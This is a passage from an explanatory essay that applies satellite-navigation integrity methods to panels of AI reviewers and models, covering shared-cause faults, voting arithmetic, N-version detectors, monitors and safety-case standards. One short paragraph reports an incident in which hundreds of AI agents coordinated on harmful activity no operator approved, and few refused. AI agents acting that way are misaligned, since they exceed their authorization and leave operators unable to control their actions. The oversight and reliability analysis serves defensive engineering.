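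A fault list for AI components needs separate entries for shared causes, just as ARAIM has for constellation-wide faults. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of faults that could reach enough AI reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three reviewers read the same outdated monitoring data, the count is one, because that single fault reaches enough reviewers.

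He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can't raise this count if the action still needs only three approvals, because the same three are still enough. Giving one of the three a separate data source raises the count to two. But the count is reliable only if the list of faults is complete. If two reviewers use different services that read the same database, adding that database to the list lowers the count from two to one. He and Yu have tested their method only through calculations and simulations.

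Copies of one model clearly belong on such a list. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few refused to take part.

### A panel of three models

A small calculation shows how much one shared cause can matter. All its rates are illustrative. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently wrong 5% of the time. A two-of-three vote fails if two or three of them are wrong:

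3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose two of the models share a base model with a flaw that makes both of them wrong on 2% of questions. On those questions they outvote the third model, and on the rest the vote fails as often as before:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 2.7%

The table compares ways to improve this panel. Every added or replacement model is unrelated to the others and wrong 5% of the time.

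| Panel | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, two with the shared flaw | 2.7% | 0% |
| Unrelated model improved from 5% to 1% errors | 2.3% | 0% |
| Fourth model added, ties settled by a coin toss | 1.8% | 0% |
| Fourth model added, ties left unanswered | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| One of the related pair replaced | 0.9% | 0% |
| Two models added | 0.4% | 0% |

For a system that runs three models and always has to answer, replacing one of the related pair helps most. The flaw the pair shared then affects only one model, and the other two usually outvote it. Even if the replacement were wrong 21% of the time, the panel would do no worse than before.

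Improving the unrelated model helps much less, because the related pair outvotes it whenever the flaw is active. Even if the unrelated model were perfect, the panel would still be wrong 2.2% of the time. The more accurate model is the better choice only if the flaw is active on less than about 0.4% of questions.

Adding a fourth model built on a different base turns most of the flaw's effects into two-against-two ties. If a person can settle the ties, the panel gives few wrong answers, but that person has to review 3.1% of the questions. If the fourth model is also built on the flawed base, three models are wrong together and the panel still gives wrong answers 2.0% of the time.

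A shared cause does less harm if it only makes the panel's members less accurate. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough panel still reaches the right answer if its members remain better than chance and otherwise err independently.

### Excluding a source and declining to answer

A panel of AI models can drop a suspect model, as a receiver drops a faulty satellite, but the remaining models may still agree on a wrong answer.

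*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) describes a monitor for a single model that answers questions about images. The monitor uses six overlapping questions and switches off an attribute when the answers start to disagree more. In one test it switched off "water", for which the model's average error had risen by about 60%. The system needs a separate rule for switching an attribute back on, because the model's answers could become consistent again without becoming accurate.

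The option of declining to answer carries over easily. If the three-model panel in the example answered only when all three agreed, it would be wrong 0.1% of the time but leave 16% of questions unanswered. It would trade availability for integrity, as a receiver with a strict alert limit does.

A designer can choose the voting rule based on measured errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this with the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The method allows for the fact that accepting a false claim may do more harm than rejecting a true one, and it predicted the losses on held-out questions.

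Disagreement between models can also warn that one model's answer is unreliable. According to MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, comparing a model's answer with those of similar models identifies confident mistakes more reliably than asking the same model several times, which shows only how consistent it is. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a group of models that gives a second opinion on a radiology AI tool already in use, so that doctors know when to look more closely.

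These warnings show that an answer is doubtful, but unlike a protection level, they don't give a limit on how wrong it could be.

### Outside references, proof of origin and tests

For an AI system, the counterpart of a ground station at a surveyed point is a set of cases with known answers. A company could mix invoices whose totals it has already checked into the daily work, and it would notice if the panel agreed on a wrong total for one of them. This check is weaker than the one a ground station provides, because the station receives the same signals as the users. A checked invoice only resembles the unchecked ones, so the panel could still accept a forgery among the unchecked ones.

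Proof of origin also carries over. A digital signature can show which supplier sent an invoice, much as Galileo's authentication shows where navigation data came from, though the sender can still be wrong. He and Yu's controller uses records of origin to trace each reviewer's evidence before an action goes ahead, and it blocks the action if it would take too few separate faults to produce the approvals.

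Designers can also test the combined system by feeding it false data from one source, as the organisers of Jammertest do with receivers. They could forge one document, or replace one model with a version that always gives a chosen wrong answer, and see whether the final output changes. Testing each part separately could miss faults like the one in 2014, when bad GLONASS data stopped some receivers from tracking GPS.

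### What models lack

The largest difference is that satellite measurements all depend on one physical state through a known equation, so a receiver can calculate residuals. When two models summarise the same report differently, there is no equivalent residual to calculate, and both summaries may be good.

Some AI tasks do have an equation or other test that a correct output must satisfy. On an invoice, the items and the tax must add up to the total, so simple software can detect when a model misreads one amount. A program has to pass its tests, and a formal proof has to pass a proof checker. In these cases, the check may be more useful than another model. Passing it doesn't prove that the information is true, though, because a forger can make a false invoice add up.

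Open-ended answers are harder to check. Software can split a long answer into separate claims and check some of them against a database, but it can't easily tell whether the answer left out something important. A panel can compare opinions, but it has nothing like the geometry that lets a receiver express a disagreement between satellites in metres.

Satellite operators also publish performance commitments, and the GPS fault probabilities are partly based on them. AI developers publish test scores, which usually aren't commitments about how often a model will fail on a customer's own work. Customers can measure this themselves, but the result depends on the mix of cases. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard statement. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range of possible failure rates for the vote widened from 2.6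 to 3.8 percentage points.

Satellite fault rates are based on years of monitoring, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed two models by names that did not specify a dated version, so the same name could later refer to a different model. Users can reduce this problem by fixing the version where the developer allows it and repeating the tests after every update.

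Models have the advantage of being able to answer thousands of test questions in a day, so the 4,600 error-free tests that support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 are feasible for a task with checkable answers. But repeated questions provide less evidence than new ones. The chemical study made 267 usable calls on only nine substances, which the researchers consider equivalent to between nine and 267 independent tests. Joint failures and deliberate forgeries are still much harder to test for.

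Applying navigation terms to AI without the evidence behind them could mislead users. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) distinguishes integrity from credibility, which concerns whether evidence supports the stated uncertainty. A model's stated confidence of 99% has little credibility until someone has checked how often its answers at that confidence are correct.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) applies the same standard to a proposed system that would track vehicles in road tunnels with cameras and optical fibre. The system's error limit is only a candidate protection level until tests show how often the true error stays inside it, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it gives an alert. According to the paper, this evidence is especially important because the errors of cameras and fibre may be correlated.

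### N-version machine learning

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) applies the older idea of N-version programming to AI. It proposes training models with different designs or different data for the same task and adding a separate module that takes a majority vote.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to compare two ways to get different versions. One system ran a single detector on images from up to five cameras, and the other ran up to five detectors on one image. They measured coverage, roughly the share of detections that at least one version gets right, which no vote can exceed. Coverage was 81% with one detector and one camera, 90% with five cameras, and 96% with five detectors.

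Pairs of detectors from the YOLO family covered about 85%. A pair with different designs, FCOS and SSD, covered 93%, even though SSD was the weakest of the five detectors in the first comparison. This supports choosing partners that make different mistakes.

Adding detectors or cameras didn't always improve accuracy. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588 and a vote of four detectors reached 0.609, but adding a fifth lowered the score to 0.559. Adding cameras lowered the score from 0.522 to 0.374, partly because the side cameras saw the objects from other angles.

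Programs written by AI agents suit this approach better, because researchers can run each one on a million inputs. In the replication of the Knight and Leveson experiment, Ron and colleagues found that changing the programming language gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which they could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

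Voting helped most with the worst cases. The worst single program failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting therefore helps a lot when a designer doesn't know which program is bad.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a useful measure of such gains, the improvement from voting divided by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

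### Safety cases and standards

A developer who relies on a panel may have to justify doing so to a regulator. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a product's risks stay within set limits. Developers in aviation and some other industries already have to provide one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments from dependability, for example that a system stops safely and hands over to a person when a fault occurs.

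Such an argument needs an analysis of shared causes. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) recommends established safety engineering methods, including fault trees, which trace a hazard back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. The paper distinguishes common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, from common cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood, disables several systems.

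*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. That figure is wrong if some techniques share a cause of failure, so the paper examines which ones do. A safety case that simply multiplied the ten rates would not account for shared causes.

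Rules for aircraft and cars already require designers to look for shared causes of failure. European certification rules for large aircraft don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets designers split a strict safety requirement between two redundant parts only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Neither gives a method for showing that two trained models are independent.

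Guidance for learned components is still developing. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. The integrity method has spread beyond satellites. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, adopted an integrity framework for positioning in its Release 18.

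*Homogeneous Redundancy*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that Tesla uses two AI chips that have to agree, while Waymo duplicates its braking, steering and inertial systems. A second chip that runs the same AI model on the same images guards only against broken hardware, just as a second identical satellite receiver does.
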